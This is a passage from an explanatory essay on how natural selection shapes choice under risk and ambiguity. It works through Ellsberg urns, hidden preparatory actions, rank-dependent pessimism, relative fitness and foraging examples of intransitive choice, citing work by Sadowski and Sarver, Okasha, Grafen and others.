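| A delay before breeding, shared changes in fertility | Usually averse to shared risk | No |
| A minimum of food needed to breed | Can be extremely averse to shared shortages | No |
| Partly inherited luck | Fond of small chances of very large prizes | No |
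| Small population of fixed size | Slightly averse to private risk | Approximately |
| Only the most successful breed | Reckless or cautious, depending on how many breed | No, because rank depends on others |
| Noisy choices between rewards | Neutral if choices are precise, risk-seeking if they are noisy | Only as a tendency, because choices are partly random |

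## Can selection produce ambiguity aversion and distorted probabilities?

Selection can produce ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones, if the unknown probabilities depend on something the whole population shares. It can also favor individuals who choose as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, even when each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. Some of these departures from expected utility would be best even for individuals who perceived and calculated perfectly, while others exist only because individuals perceive or calculate imperfectly.

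### The Ellsberg urn

In a small version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds one black ball and two others, each either red or yellow. A person draws one ball and wins a prize if it is a color they bet on. Most people would rather bet on black than on red, but most would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Both times they prefer the bet whose probability they know, which is 1/3 for black and 2/3 for red or yellow.

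No belief about the urn can lead an expected-utility maximizer to make both choices. The first makes sense only if she thinks the chance of red is below 1/3, and the second only if she thinks it is above 1/3. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow wins under both, so the two choices together violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a result two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

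In *Adaptive Preferences*, Sadowski and Sarver (2024) calculate how fast types grow if they take these bets in every generation. The urn has two red balls, two yellow balls, or one of each, with equal probability. Its composition is the same for everyone in a generation, but each individual makes her own draw. Suppose a winner has four offspring and a loser has one. The table gives each type's growth factor under each composition and in the long run.

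| Winning colors | Two red | One of each | Two yellow | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Black or yellow | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.88 |
| Red or yellow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

The favored type therefore makes the same two choices as most people. After a hundred typical generations, a type that bets on black outnumbers one that bets on red by about 15,000 to one, and a type that bets on "red or yellow" outnumbers one that bets on "black or yellow" by about fifty to one. Yet an individual is as likely to draw red as black, since the chance of red, averaged over the three compositions, is also 1/3.

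Sadowski and Sarver assign one offspring to a win and none to a loss. The ranking is the same, but with these numbers a type that always bets on red dies out the first time the urn has no red ball.

Tossing a coin doesn't help in either of Ellsberg's choices, because the better bet already removes all the shared uncertainty. But it helps a type that must choose between red and yellow. If half its members bet on each color, a third of all members win whatever the composition, so the type doubles in every generation, just as it would by betting on black.

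The favored type can also be described as pessimistic about the urn. Let μ be the true probabilities of the three compositions and *m*(ω) the type's growth factor under composition ω. It follows from a theorem of Sadowski and Sarver that

E<sub>μ</sub>[ln *m*] = min<sub>*q*</sub> { ln E<sub>*q*</sub>[*m*] + R(μ‖*q*) },

where *q* can be any probabilities for the compositions that do not rule one out. The term R(μ‖*q*) = Σ μ ln(μ/*q*), called relative entropy, measures how far *q* is from μ, and keeps the pessimism within bounds. For the bet on red, the minimum is at probabilities of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. The type thus treats the urn without red balls as if it came up more than half the time, instead of a third. For the bet on black, the composition makes no difference, and the minimizing *q* is simply μ.

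### Unknown probabilities and shared uncertainty

The urn's three compositions occur with fixed frequencies, and selection would favor the same choices even if everyone knew those frequencies. Selection therefore favors aversion to shared uncertainty, which amounts to ambiguity aversion only where unknown probabilities and shared uncertainty occur together.

Selection no longer favors avoiding unknown probabilities if each individual has her own urn, filled independently of the others. Some urns then have two red balls and others have none, so a third of the members who bet on red win in every generation. The growth factor is 2 for red and for black, and 3 for both of the other bets. Each individual still knows as little about the probabilities as before, and Sadowski and Sarver acknowledge that ambiguity aversion would need a different explanation in this case.

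They mention one from Halevy and Feltkamp, which applies when a person bets repeatedly on the same urn. Suppose an individual draws twice from her own urn, replacing the ball after the first draw, and gets one unit of food for each win. Betting on black and betting on red both bring 2/3 of a unit on average. But the two bets on red tend to win or lose together, because both depend on how many red balls her urn contains. If her number of offspring is the square root of her food, she has 0.60 offspring on average with black and 0.56 with red. This difference comes from ordinary caution about food and disappears if she draws only once.

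Sadowski and Sarver think that unknown probabilities usually go with shared uncertainty outside the laboratory, and give the examples of financial returns, natural disasters and climate change. One reason is that private risks are easier to learn about. If a thousand hunters each try a valley once in the same season, their results will show the success rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the season gives only one observation of whether years are wet or dry, and after thirty years the estimated chance of a wet year could still easily be off by 15 points. Private risks can also depend on a shared unknown. Whether a new medicine cures one patient may be independent of whether it cures the next, but if the medicine has had little testing, its success rate is uncertain for all of them at once.

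So unfamiliar odds may have been a fairly good sign of shared risk, and a general dislike of them could have helped individuals who had no better way to recognize it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how reliable the sign was. A draw from a laboratory urn does not affect the subject's relatives, so the theory explains her choice only if she applies a habit that evolved in other situations. Sadowski and Sarver take no position on whether people do this.

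### Preparing for a gamble

Sadowski and Sarver's main addition to Robson's model is a hidden action, which can produce violations of expected utility even when all risk is private. Each individual chooses a gamble and also takes a second action that affects how many offspring each outcome will bring, but an observer sees only the gamble. For example, economic data may include a person's occupation but not where she decided to live, or whether she was vaccinated but not how many people she met afterwards. In other animals, the hidden action can be a fast and reversible change in the body, which biologists call phenotypic flexibility.

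In the model, choosing a hidden action means choosing a fitness function *f* from a set *F* of available ones. The individual has to do so before she learns the outcome of the gamble. A gamble's long-run growth rate is then

max<sub>*f* ∈ *F*</sub> E<sub>ω</sub>[ln E(*f*(*r*) | ω)],

which is the earlier growth formula with the best available fitness function for that gamble. (If some risk is shared, the type may do better still by randomizing its hidden actions.) When all risk is private, there is only one state ω, and the favored type ranks gambles by the highest E[*f*(*r*)] it can reach.

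Suppose an animal can enter the breeding season with either an active or a thrifty body. With an active body it has no offspring if it finds no food, 3 if it finds 3 units and 3.5 if it finds 4. With a thrifty body it has 1, 1.6 and 2 offspring in the same three cases. The table shows its average number of offspring for four gambles, each of which brings no food if it fails.

| Gamble | Active body | Thrifty body | Better of the two |
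|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units for certain | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 80% chance of 4 units | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 25% chance of 3 units | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 20% chance of 4 units | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The favored type takes a certain 3 units of food over an 80 percent chance of 4, but takes a 20 percent chance of 4 over a 25 percent chance of 3. The second pair of gambles is the first pair, each mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing, so this reversal violates the independence axiom. It happens because adding a large chance of nothing makes the thrifty body the better preparation. With a thrifty body, the fourth unit of food adds two thirds as many offspring as the first three together, compared with one sixth with an active body.

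People make the same reversal in another of Allais's examples. Sadowski and Sarver derive it from two smooth fitness functions, using the same amounts and probabilities as Allais.

These animals still maximize expected offspring. Their choices satisfy independence if an observer records both the body and the gamble, but violate it if the observer records only the food. Economists have known since Harry Markowitz's work in 1959 that unobserved decisions can have this effect on human choices. If the animal could instead adjust its body after finding the food, it would have 1, 3 or 3.5 offspring from 0, 3 or 4 units of food, and would maximize expected utility with those numbers of offspring as its utilities.

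Shared risk can make mixtures more attractive, so a type that faces the wet-and-dry problem should choose between actions at random. Having to prepare makes mixtures less attractive. An animal that is certain to get nothing has one offspring, and one that is certain to get 4 units has 3.5, so an expected-utility maximizer would value an even chance of either at 2.25. Here that chance brings at most 1.75 offspring on average, because no single body suits both outcomes. An animal that has to prepare should therefore prefer to know what is coming.

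### Weighting outcomes by rank

An observer who knew nothing about the bodies might conclude that the animals distort probabilities. Rank-dependent utility, one of the main alternatives to expected utility theory, describes such distortion. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability that a gamble's outcome is no better than *z*. The theory applies an increasing function φ to *P*, where φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. The weight on an outcome is the amount by which φ(*P*) rises at that outcome, and the value of the gamble is the weighted sum of the utilities.

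If φ(*x*) = *x*, the weights equal the probabilities, and the theory reduces to expected utility. If φ rises steeply at first and then flattens, the worst outcomes have weights above their probabilities, a pattern known as pessimism. Simpler theories transform each probability separately and can rank a gamble above one that dominates it. Transforming cumulative probabilities avoids this defect.

This example uses a family of fitness functions from Sadowski and Sarver to show how preparation can look like pessimism. An animal can prepare for any amount of food. If it finds exactly that amount, it has one offspring per unit. Each missing unit reduces its number of offspring by 1.5, while each extra unit adds only 0.5.

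Suppose the animal will find 2 units of food with probability ¼ and 6 with probability ¾. It does best to prepare for 6, which gives it 6 offspring three times in four and none otherwise, or 4.5 on average. If the probabilities are reversed, it does best to prepare for 2 and has 2.5 offspring on average. The average amounts of food in the two gambles are 5 and 3 units. An observer who believed that one unit of food always means one offspring could explain the shortfall in offspring by saying that the animal treats a 25 percent chance of the bad outcome as 37.5 percent, and a 75 percent chance as 87.5 percent. Those are the weights of rank-dependent utility with φ(*x*) = 1.5*x* up to one half and φ(*x*) = 0.5 + 0.5*x* above it.

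Sadowski and Sarver prove that for every pessimistic φ with a steadily flattening curve and every bounded, nondecreasing utility function, there is a set of fitness functions for which selection favors exactly the choices over private gambles that rank-dependent utility implies. Another set reproduces a theory in which the individual considers all the probabilities close to the true ones and judges each gamble by the worst of them.

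These results show that selection could have favored rank-dependent utility, given the right set of hidden actions, but not that any species had such a set. Several well-known rivals of expected utility overlap with the model only where they agree with expected utility. The rank-dependent theorem covers only pessimism, but many people also seem to overweight small chances of very good outcomes, as when they buy lottery tickets.

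Combining hidden actions with shared uncertainty gives a more testable prediction. Sadowski and Sarver discuss an experiment in which Abdellaoui and colleagues compared bets on an urn containing eight balls of eight different colors with bets on an urn containing an unknown mixture of those colors. When the chance of winning was more than even, the typical subject discounted the unknown urn. When a win was unlikely, there was no significant difference. A model with two fitness functions can produce this pattern, but a model with only one cannot, because it implies a discount at every probability. People who show this pattern should then also violate expected utility when the probabilities are known.

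The evidence for such a link is mixed. Sadowski and Sarver cite a finding by Dean and Ortoleva that ambiguity aversion is correlated with violations of independence. The working paper *Is it All Connected?* reports that ambiguity aversion is related to risk aversion, but finds no evidence that it is related to probability weighting. Some of Abdellaoui's subjects preferred the unknown urn when a win was unlikely, which the model does not allow.

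### Pessimism as a correction

In *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Price and Jones (2020) derive pessimism from a limit on what individuals' utility functions can represent, whereas none of the choices so far depends on a limit to what individuals can calculate. They begin with herders in northern Kenya, who can trade some of their goats for camels. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but goats often die in droughts. A household that keeps only goats has a 0.4 percent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70 percent for one with a mixed herd of mostly camels.

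This is because chances of survival multiply over time. A household with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten years. A household that is certain to survive nine of those years and certain to fail in the other has the same average annual chance, 90 percent, but cannot survive all ten.

Price and Jones divide the path from choice to fitness into two levels. At the lower level, consumption affects survival and fertility at each age, and the individual's utility function represents those effects. At the upper level, survival and fertility determine the type's long-run growth rate, which falls as they vary more from one period to the next. An individual who ranks options by average fertility ignores this variation and so overvalues variable options. Giving too much weight to bad outcomes can offset that error. Price and Jones conclude that selection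 favors pessimistic weights of the kind found in rank-dependent utility.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the variation is shared. If luck were private and the population large, pessimism would only slow the type's growth. The second is that utility may represent only the lower level, so any correction has to come through the weights. Without that restriction, a type that faces fully shared risk in separate generations could use the logarithm of its number of offspring as its utility and choose correctly with undistorted probabilities.

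Rank-dependent weights are also an imperfect correction. Suppose that each generation, a shared coin toss decides whether everyone has four offspring or some smaller number. The last column of the table shows the weight on the good outcome that makes the weighted average equal the long-run growth factor.

| Offspring after tails | Average offspring | Long-run growth factor | Weight on heads that corrects the average |
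|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 0.63 | 14% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

All the weights are below 50 percent, as Price and Jones's argument implies. But the right weight depends on how bad the bad outcome is, while rank-dependent utility allows only one weight for the better of two equally likely outcomes. The best weighting function is therefore a compromise that depends on which gambles the type usually faces. Price and Jones accept that the best degree of pessimism varies with the environment, and claim only that some pessimism is always favored.

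### Misperceived gambles

In *Risk Perception*, Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) study individuals who perceive rewards imperfectly. Rewards are measured in units that make the gamble with the highest average reward the best one, so the right choice is always risk-neutral. An individual evaluates a gamble by sampling impressions of its reward in each possible state of the world, for example from memory. Each impression is a signal *m*(*r*) plus random noise, where *r* is the reward and *m* is an increasing function. She then uses these impressions to estimate the gamble's value.

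Because *m* has a limited range, it cannot be steep everywhere, and where it is flat she has trouble telling rewards apart. She must also divide a limited number of samples among the states. Netzer and colleagues calculate which *m* and which division of samples lose the least reward when the number of samples is large.

A mistaken estimate of a gamble's value changes an agent's choice only if the value of the safe alternative lies between the estimate and the true value. Both the chance of this and the loss when it happens are proportional to the size of the error, so the expected loss is proportional to the square of the error.

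If moderate rewards are the most common, the best *m* is S-shaped, steep around typical rewards and flat at the extremes. She also does best to sample unlikely states more often than their probabilities warrant, because in a near-tie the extreme rewards, which she perceives least precisely, tend to belong to unlikely states. An extreme reward in a likely state would usually make the gamble clearly good or clearly bad. Both features resemble prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which the value function is S-shaped and small probabilities get too much weight.

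With many samples, however, neither feature distorts the final choice if she interprets the signals correctly. Suppose that *m*(*r*) = √*r* over the relevant range, and that a gamble pays 4 or 36 with equal probability. The signals average 2 in one state and 6 in the other. If she keeps the two states apart, she recovers the rewards 4 and 36 and values the gamble correctly at 20. But if she wrongly assumes that both states pay the same, she averages all the signals to get 4 and concludes that the reward is 16. If, in addition, three quarters of her samples come from the state that pays 4, the average signal is 3 and her estimate falls to 9.

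In that case she chooses between such gambles and safe amounts exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would, with *m* as her utility function and the sampling frequencies as her probabilities. But her choices result from a mistake and lose reward on average. If she distinguishes some states but not others, she distorts only the part of the risk that she fails to distinguish. For instance, a traveler who thinks of her luggage as either damaged or undamaged may overestimate the average damage if an insurance advertisement makes her think mainly of total loss.

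Netzer and colleagues call their explanation a maladaptation argument. They assume that ways of perceiving rewards evolved in a simple environment where individuals interpreted the signals correctly, and that people still use them for complicated gambles, where they interpret the signals too crudely. Selection favored the perception but not the distorted choices. In Wu and Pulcu's simulation, by contrast, the risk-seeking types succeeded because a distortion reduced their errors in choosing.

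If departures from expected-value choice come from misperception, experience should reduce them. Netzer and colleagues model an individual who becomes risk-neutral after learning to distinguish all the relevant states, and they cite experiments in which experience with a decision moved people toward risk neutrality. Understanding a gamble better would not remove the departures that Sadowski and Sarver derive. An individual who knew everything about the Ellsberg urn except its composition should still bet on black if the rest of her type faced the same urn, and an animal that had to prepare before finding food should still choose as if it were pessimistic.

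## Are the favored preferences incoherent?

The favored preferences are incoherent if outcomes are defined as an individual's own number of offspring. They can satisfy every axiom of expected utility if each individual's offspring are measured against the population average, or if the whole type is treated as the chooser. These redescriptions would mean little if they could fit any behavior, or if a trader could still lead the favored type into a guaranteed loss.

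### Three descriptions of one rule

| Chooser | Outcome | Utility | Does expected utility fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Her own offspring | Any increasing function | Only if all risk is private or all risk is shared |
| Individual | Her offspring divided by the population average | The ratio itself | Yes, if the type can randomize freely |
| Type | Its growth factor in each generation | The logarithm of the factor | Yes |

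The wet-and-dry example, in which 70 percent of years are wet, can test all three. Action A brings four offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, and action B does the reverse. The favored type chooses A five times in six, which multiplies its population by 3.5 in wet years and 1.5 in dry ones.

An individual's own offspring cannot explain this rule, because anyone who simply wanted more offspring would always choose A. Okasha notes that expected utility over own offspring does work in two extreme cases. Utility is the number of offspring if all risk is private, and the logarithm of that number if all risk is shared. No single function works in both cases, and a type whose members toss private coins under shared weather faces both kinds of risk at once.

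The second description uses relative fitness. If nearly everyone belongs to the favored type, the population average is 3.5 in wet years and 1.5 in dry ones. The expected relative fitness of each action is then

A: 0.7 × 4/3.5 + 0.3 × 1/1.5 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

B: 0.7 × 1/3.5 + 0.3 × 4/1.5 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

The two actions are equally good, as they must be if an expected-utility maximizer is willing to toss a coin between them. B makes up for its poor odds because four offspring are a much larger share of the next generation in a dry year than in a wet one.

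The balance depends on what everyone else does. If the whole population chose A, an individual who chose B would have an expected relative fitness of about 1.38. If only half chose A, the expected relative fitness would be 1.24 for A and 0.76 for B. Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, treated this as a game between individuals who care about their offspring relative to the average. He showed that the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by switching alone, and that selection favors the mix of actions in that equilibrium.

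The same choices also fit an individual who counts only her own offspring but misjudges how likely wet and dry years are. Okasha takes from the biologist John McNamara the result that the distorted probability of each state is proportional to its true probability divided by the population's average offspring in that state. Here 0.7/3.5 and 0.3/1.5 are both 0.2, so she acts as if wet and dry years were equally common, and under those probabilities both actions bring 2.5 offspring on average. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she cares about her relative success or exaggerates the chance of a dry year.

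In the third description, the type itself chooses, and its utility is the logarithm of its growth factor. This chooser satisfies independence, even though its members toss coins. For a type, a mixture of "everyone chooses A" and "everyone chooses B" is a single toss that decides for all. When wet and dry years are equally common, that toss is as good as either option alone. Separate tosses by the members are a different and better option. The difference is similar to that between an investor splitting her money across two funds and tossing a coin to decide which fund gets all of it.

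A short calculation connects the last two descriptions. Suppose a type multiplies by *m*(ω) in state ω, and a small share ε of its members switch to an action that brings *d*(ω) offspring on average. The type's long-run growth rate changes by approximately

ε(E[*d*(ω)/*m*(ω)] − 1).

Growth is therefore highest when no available action has an expected relative fitness above 1. The logarithm disappears because one individual is a negligible part of a large type, so her effect on its growth is proportional to her number of offspring.

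This argument assumes that the type can use any mixture of the available actions. The assumption matters in the earlier example of the dominated gamble, where private gamblers grow by a factor of 3 and shared gamblers by a factor of 2.93. In a population of private gamblers, an individual who takes the shared gamble has an expected relative fitness of 3.1/3, or about 1.03, so a maximizer of expected relative fitness would take it. If members can randomize, the best rule is to take the shared gamble about 30 percent of the time, which gives a growth factor of about 3.015. Both gambles then have an expected relative fitness of 1. If members cannot randomize, the private gamblers win without maximizing expected relative fitness, and they fit only the description that treats the type as the chooser.

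### Is the maximizer the individual or the type?

In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen argues that the maximizing agent should be the individual, not the type. He accepts that the successful type has the highest geometric mean, but objects that a type makes no decisions and that biologists find the appearance of design in individual organisms. He concludes that a description in terms of maximizing should explain an individual's behavior by her own situation.

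He thinks bet hedging fails to do this because it suggests that an individual should avoid variation in her own number of offspring. In his example, wet and dry years are equally common, and a parent divides her effort between young that survive only in wet years and young that survive only in dry ones. If all parents divide their effort alike, an even division is best. If each parent instead tosses a coin to decide whether to put 80 or 20 percent of her effort into the wet-year young, her own number of surviving young varies much more. But the type as a whole has the same number of surviving young every year as it did under even division, so selection favors neither rule over the other.

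Coin-flippers also no longer seem altruistic when fitness is measured relative to the population. A member who chooses B expects fewer offspring than she would with A, but not fewer relative to the population average. Grafen compares contributing one offspring to a population of ten with contributing a thousand to a population of a million. The single offspring is a hundred times larger as a share of its population, and is likely to leave many more descendants in the long run.

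But if A and B are equally good for the individual, her preferences do not explain why she should choose A five times in six rather than always. She loses nothing by choosing A once, but if all her descendants inherit a habit of always choosing A, their share of the population falls by about 2.8 percent in a typical generation. One can use relative fitness to evaluate a single act while the rest of the type follows the best rule, but comparing inherited rules still requires the growth rate.

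When the success of a trait depends on how common it is, selection typically does not maximize average fitness, and *Formal Darwinism* (2014), a critical response, calls it implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related. Average relative fitness cannot rise, because it equals 1 in every population by definition. This objection leaves intact the claim that, at the end point of selection, no individual could do better by acting differently.

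The individual's description is more useful for explaining why an organism's behavior suits its circumstances, but the type's description applies more widely because it does not require free randomization. Where both apply, they imply the same behavior, so we cannot decide between them by observing choices.

### News about the urn

Coherence also concerns how choices change when information arrives. Dynamic consistency means sticking to the plan one preferred before the news arrived. Consequentialism, in decision theory, means choosing after the news without considering what would have happened had the news been different. An expected-utility maximizer who updates her probabilities correctly satisfies both conditions, but people with Ellsberg's preferences generally cannot satisfy both. Some economists have taken this as a sign that ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

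In a paper on updating, published in final form in June 2026, Sadowski and Sarver show that selection favors preferences that are dynamically consistent but not consequentialist. Their main example uses the earlier Ellsberg urn, which holds one black ball and two that are red or yellow. Before an individual finalizes her bet, she learns only whether the ball she drew is yellow.

The problem has two versions: a yellow ball always wins in one and always loses in the other. In both, an individual whose ball is not yellow bets on either red or black. As before, a winner has four offspring and a loser has one, and the three compositions are equally likely. The table shows how fast the type grows if every member who hears "not yellow" makes the same bet.

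| Urn's other two balls | Members who hear "yellow" | Yellow wins, bet on red | Yellow wins, bet on black | Yellow loses, bet on red | Yellow loses, bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red | None | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| One of each | One third | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two yellow | Two thirds | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Long-run growth factor | | 3.00 | 2.88 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

After hearing "not yellow", the type should bet on red if yellow wins and on black if yellow loses. Yet in both versions, an individual who hears "not yellow" is equally likely to have a red or a black ball. Her best bet depends on whether a yellow ball would have won, although she already knows she did not draw one.

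This is because other members of her type did draw yellow balls. If yellow wins, those members do well when the urn has many yellow balls. Bets on red do well when it has few yellow balls, so the two groups offset each other and the type triples whatever the urn's composition. If yellow loses, a bet on red would fail in the same urns in which many members already hold a losing yellow ball, whereas a bet on black has the same chance in every urn.

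Sadowski and Sarver derive a general formula for such choices. Let *s*(ω) be the share of members who receive a given piece of news in state ω. Let *g*(ω) be their average number of offspring under the option in question, and *h*(ω) the average for members who receive other news. The favored type chooses the option with the highest

E<sub>ω</sub>[ln(*s*(ω)*g*(ω) + (1 − *s*(ω))*h*(ω))].

This is the ordinary growth formula with the members grouped by the news they heard. It measures success the same way before and after the news, so the best plan is still best to follow once the news arrives. If all risk is private, there is only one state, and the other groups' results add the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect the choice. With shared risk, those results vary with the state and remain inside the logarithm, so they can affect the choice.

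Sadowski and Sarver call this dependence an externality, which in economics means an effect of one person's choice on others that she would not ordinarily take into account. Hanany and Klibanoff had earlier made ambiguity-averse choices dynamically consistent by letting a person's updated beliefs depend on her earlier plan. In the evolutionary model, beliefs follow the standard rules of probability, and the earlier plan matters only because the rest of the type is carrying it out.

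The preferences are consequentialist again if outcomes are measured by relative fitness. The yellow-ball branch did not occur for this individual, but it did for others, and their offspring are part of the average against which hers are measured, so she is responding only to things that actually happen. Grafen cites a result by Haccou and Iwasa that selection still maximizes expected relative fitness when individuals have partial information about the state. As in the wet-and-dry example, though, a single member is indifferent once everyone else follows the best plan. The strict preferences in the table apply to cases where all members who hear the same news switch together.

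Private risk can produce a similar effect when an animal has to prepare for it. Suppose the earlier animal, which could have an active or a thrifty body, has a 75 percent chance of finding nothing and will otherwise choose between a certain 3 units of food and an 80 percent chance of 4. If it must settle its body before it learns whether it has escaped the first danger, its best plan is to have a thrifty body and gamble. Once it has escaped, it still prefers the gamble, which brings 1.8 offspring on average, to the certain food, which brings 1.6. An animal that never faced the first danger would have an active body and take the certain 3 units. The two animals have the same options left but choose differently because one had to prepare for a danger that has now passed.

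If both animals can choose their bodies after the news, they choose an active body and the certain food. The first animal's average over both stages rises from 1.2 offspring to 1.5. Sadowski and Sarver prove that rank-dependent utility can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism when all risk is private and preparation comes after the news. If preparation comes first, consequentialism fails. This supports Mark Machina's 1989 argument that people who violate expected utility should stick to their plans, even if that means giving up consequentialism.

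### Can a trader exploit the favored type?

The usual argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent preferences can be led to accept, one by one, trades that together leave her certainly worse off. The simplest such series exploits circular preferences. In a stable environment, the favored type cannot be exploited this way, because each option has a single growth rate and ranking options by that rate cannot produce circular preferences.

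A trader can exploit Ellsberg's preferences with a subtler series of trades. Suppose an individual holds a bet on "black or yellow" and prefers "red or yellow", so she pays a small fee to swap. If her ball is yellow, both bets win and she has wasted the fee. If it is not yellow, the trader tells her so and offers to exchange red for black for a second fee. If she always prefers black to red after such news, she accepts and is back to the bet she started with. In total, she loses one fee if her ball is yellow and two if it is not.

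She loses money whichever color she always prefers after the news. If she always preferred red, the trader would start her with a bet on red alone. She would pay to change it to black before the news, and pay again to change it back if her ball was not yellow.

The favored type pays the first fee if the fee is smaller than the gain in growth, but it refuses the second trade. Its choice after the news depends on the bet it planned to hold, so the trader cannot get it to reverse the first trade. A consequentialist might pay to avoid the news if she foresaw that it would lead her to abandon a better plan. The favored type has no need to do so, because it can always carry out the plan it would have followed without the news.

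Choosing the dominated private gamble involves no certain loss either, because it depends on a different coin from the shared gamble and sometimes pays more. Suppose each unit of food brings one offspring, and a trader takes over the shared gamble from every member of the rival type that takes it, giving each a private toss in return. The trader gains 1.1 units per member after heads and loses 0.9 after tails. Like an insurer, he profits on average because he bears a risk that would otherwise slow the type's growth.

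A trader could still exploit an individual in other ways. He could falsely tell her that everyone shares a risk that is hers alone, and charge her for worthless protection. He could also change her surroundings between trades. If he controlled the water in a valley, she might pay for the option that is better when the valley is wet, then pay again to give it up after the valley dries out, and he could repeat the cycle. She is vulnerable to this if she wrongly expects each change to last.

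The result also does not guarantee that real animals have the favored rule. A type that always bets on black after hearing "not yellow" loses about 4 percent in growth per generation if it faces the version in which yellow wins every generation. If the problem arises in only one generation out of a hundred, the loss falls to about 0.04 percent per generation. Selection against such a rule would then be slow, and an individual who followed it could still fall for the trader's offers.

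### Does redescription make coherence empty?

One might object that redescribing outcomes can make any behavior coherent. A person might pay to exchange an orange for an apple, the apple for a pear, and the pear for an orange. Her preferences are circular if the first and last oranges are the same outcome, but not if "an orange received for a pear" counts as a different one. If every such distinction is allowed, the axioms rule out nothing. Okasha describes the recovery of expected utility through relative fitness as an example of the familiar lesson that a richer description of a decision can often remove an apparent irrationality.

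Distinguishing outcomes by relative fitness is less arbitrary than distinguishing them by an orange's history. Relative fitness follows from the growth calculation before anyone has observed a choice, and an observer can measure it by counting offspring. Equating utility with relative fitness also rules out many patterns of choice. Suppose a type in the wet-and-dry example chose A exactly 70 percent of the time, matching the frequency of wet years. A would then have an expected relative fitness of 1.06 and B only 0.86, so members maximizing expected relative fitness would never choose B, yet these members would choose it 30 percent of the time.

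A description of behavior may still be a poor account of what an animal wants. Okasha thinks it would be hard for natural selection to produce individuals who care about relative offspring, since they would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between relatives, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Selection can favor cooperation in that game, and it has made people care about their relatives, so their preferences match their behavior. Caring about the population average is much harder, and he concludes that selection may instead produce individuals who care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and who therefore violate expected utility under shared risk.

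An animal facing a familiar problem does not need to know the population average to choose A five times in six, because an inherited tendency to do so is enough. Relative fitness then describes the rule without being represented in the animal's brain. The animal must keep track of others when it meets new gambles, for which it has no inherited tendency.

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, gives more general reasons for caution. He divides the analogy between fitness and utility into two claims: that the two often rank options in the same order, and that fitness plays the same role in biology as utility does in economics. He finds the first plausible within limits, although people also want things because they are popular or entertaining. He considers the second highly problematic.

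One of his reasons is that selection improves existing traits in small steps and can stop at a local peak, while the maximizer of economic theory picks the best of all available options. This makes no difference in the wet-and-dry example, because the growth rate has only one peak as the share choosing A varies. In more complicated problems, selection may reach a worse rule than a maximizer would choose, even with the right utility function.

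Schulz also compares two ways of changing the value of an option. Prairie dogs that face extreme temperatures can dig tunnels, which makes the bodies they already have better suited to their surroundings, and biologists see no problem with this. A person who cannot get what she wants may come to want what she has, which many economists and philosophers find theoretically dubious. The comparison suggests a limit on redescription. If a theorist may adjust the utilities until existing behavior maximizes them, the claim that it does so has no content. The utilities need some basis other than the choices they are supposed to explain, and the growth of types provides one.

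### Foragers that seem to choose in circles

Circular choices are a harder case, because an organism that ranks its options by any single quantity should never make them. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) lists starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and amoebas among the organisms that have violated standard principles of rational choice. Biologists have shown that some such violations can be the best way to forage.

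*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) traces these violations to the options an animal does not currently choose, which can insure it against a run of bad luck. In an invented example, a bird gathers food for its young over a hundred days. A rich patch yields 3 units a day but has a 10 percent daily chance of exhausting the bird. A steady patch yields 2 units a day and a poor patch 1.9, both without risk. An exhausted bird can recover in a day at the steady patch, but it dies if only the other two patches are available.

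At the start of the season, the bird chooses the rich patch over the steady one, since it can retreat to the steady patch when exhausted. It chooses the steady patch over the poor one because the poor one brings less. But if only the poor and rich patches are available, it chooses the poor one, because relying on the rich patch would bring about 30 units before the bird died, compared with 190 from the poor patch over the whole season. These choices form a cycle, although each is the best available.

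McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can also violate transitivity. The value of an option depends on what else will be available, since a current option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. The time an item takes to handle matters for the same reason. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. A house that takes longer to renovate delays the next purchase, so its value depends on what else will come up for sale.

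Suppose a forager spends one minute on each search. A seed contains 5 units of food and takes 1 minute to eat, a nut contains 8 and takes 3 minutes, and a large shellfish contains 16 and takes 9 minutes. In places with nuts, every search finds one. In places with seeds or shellfish, each turns up independently in a tenth of searches. The table shows the long-run rate of food gain for each choice the forager could make when it finds both items.

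| Foods in the area | Units per minute if it takes the first | Units per minute if it takes the second | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and nuts | 2.03 | 2.00 | Seed |
| Nuts and shellfish | 2.00 | 1.91 | Nut |
| Seeds and shellfish | 1.02 | 1.03 | Shellfish |

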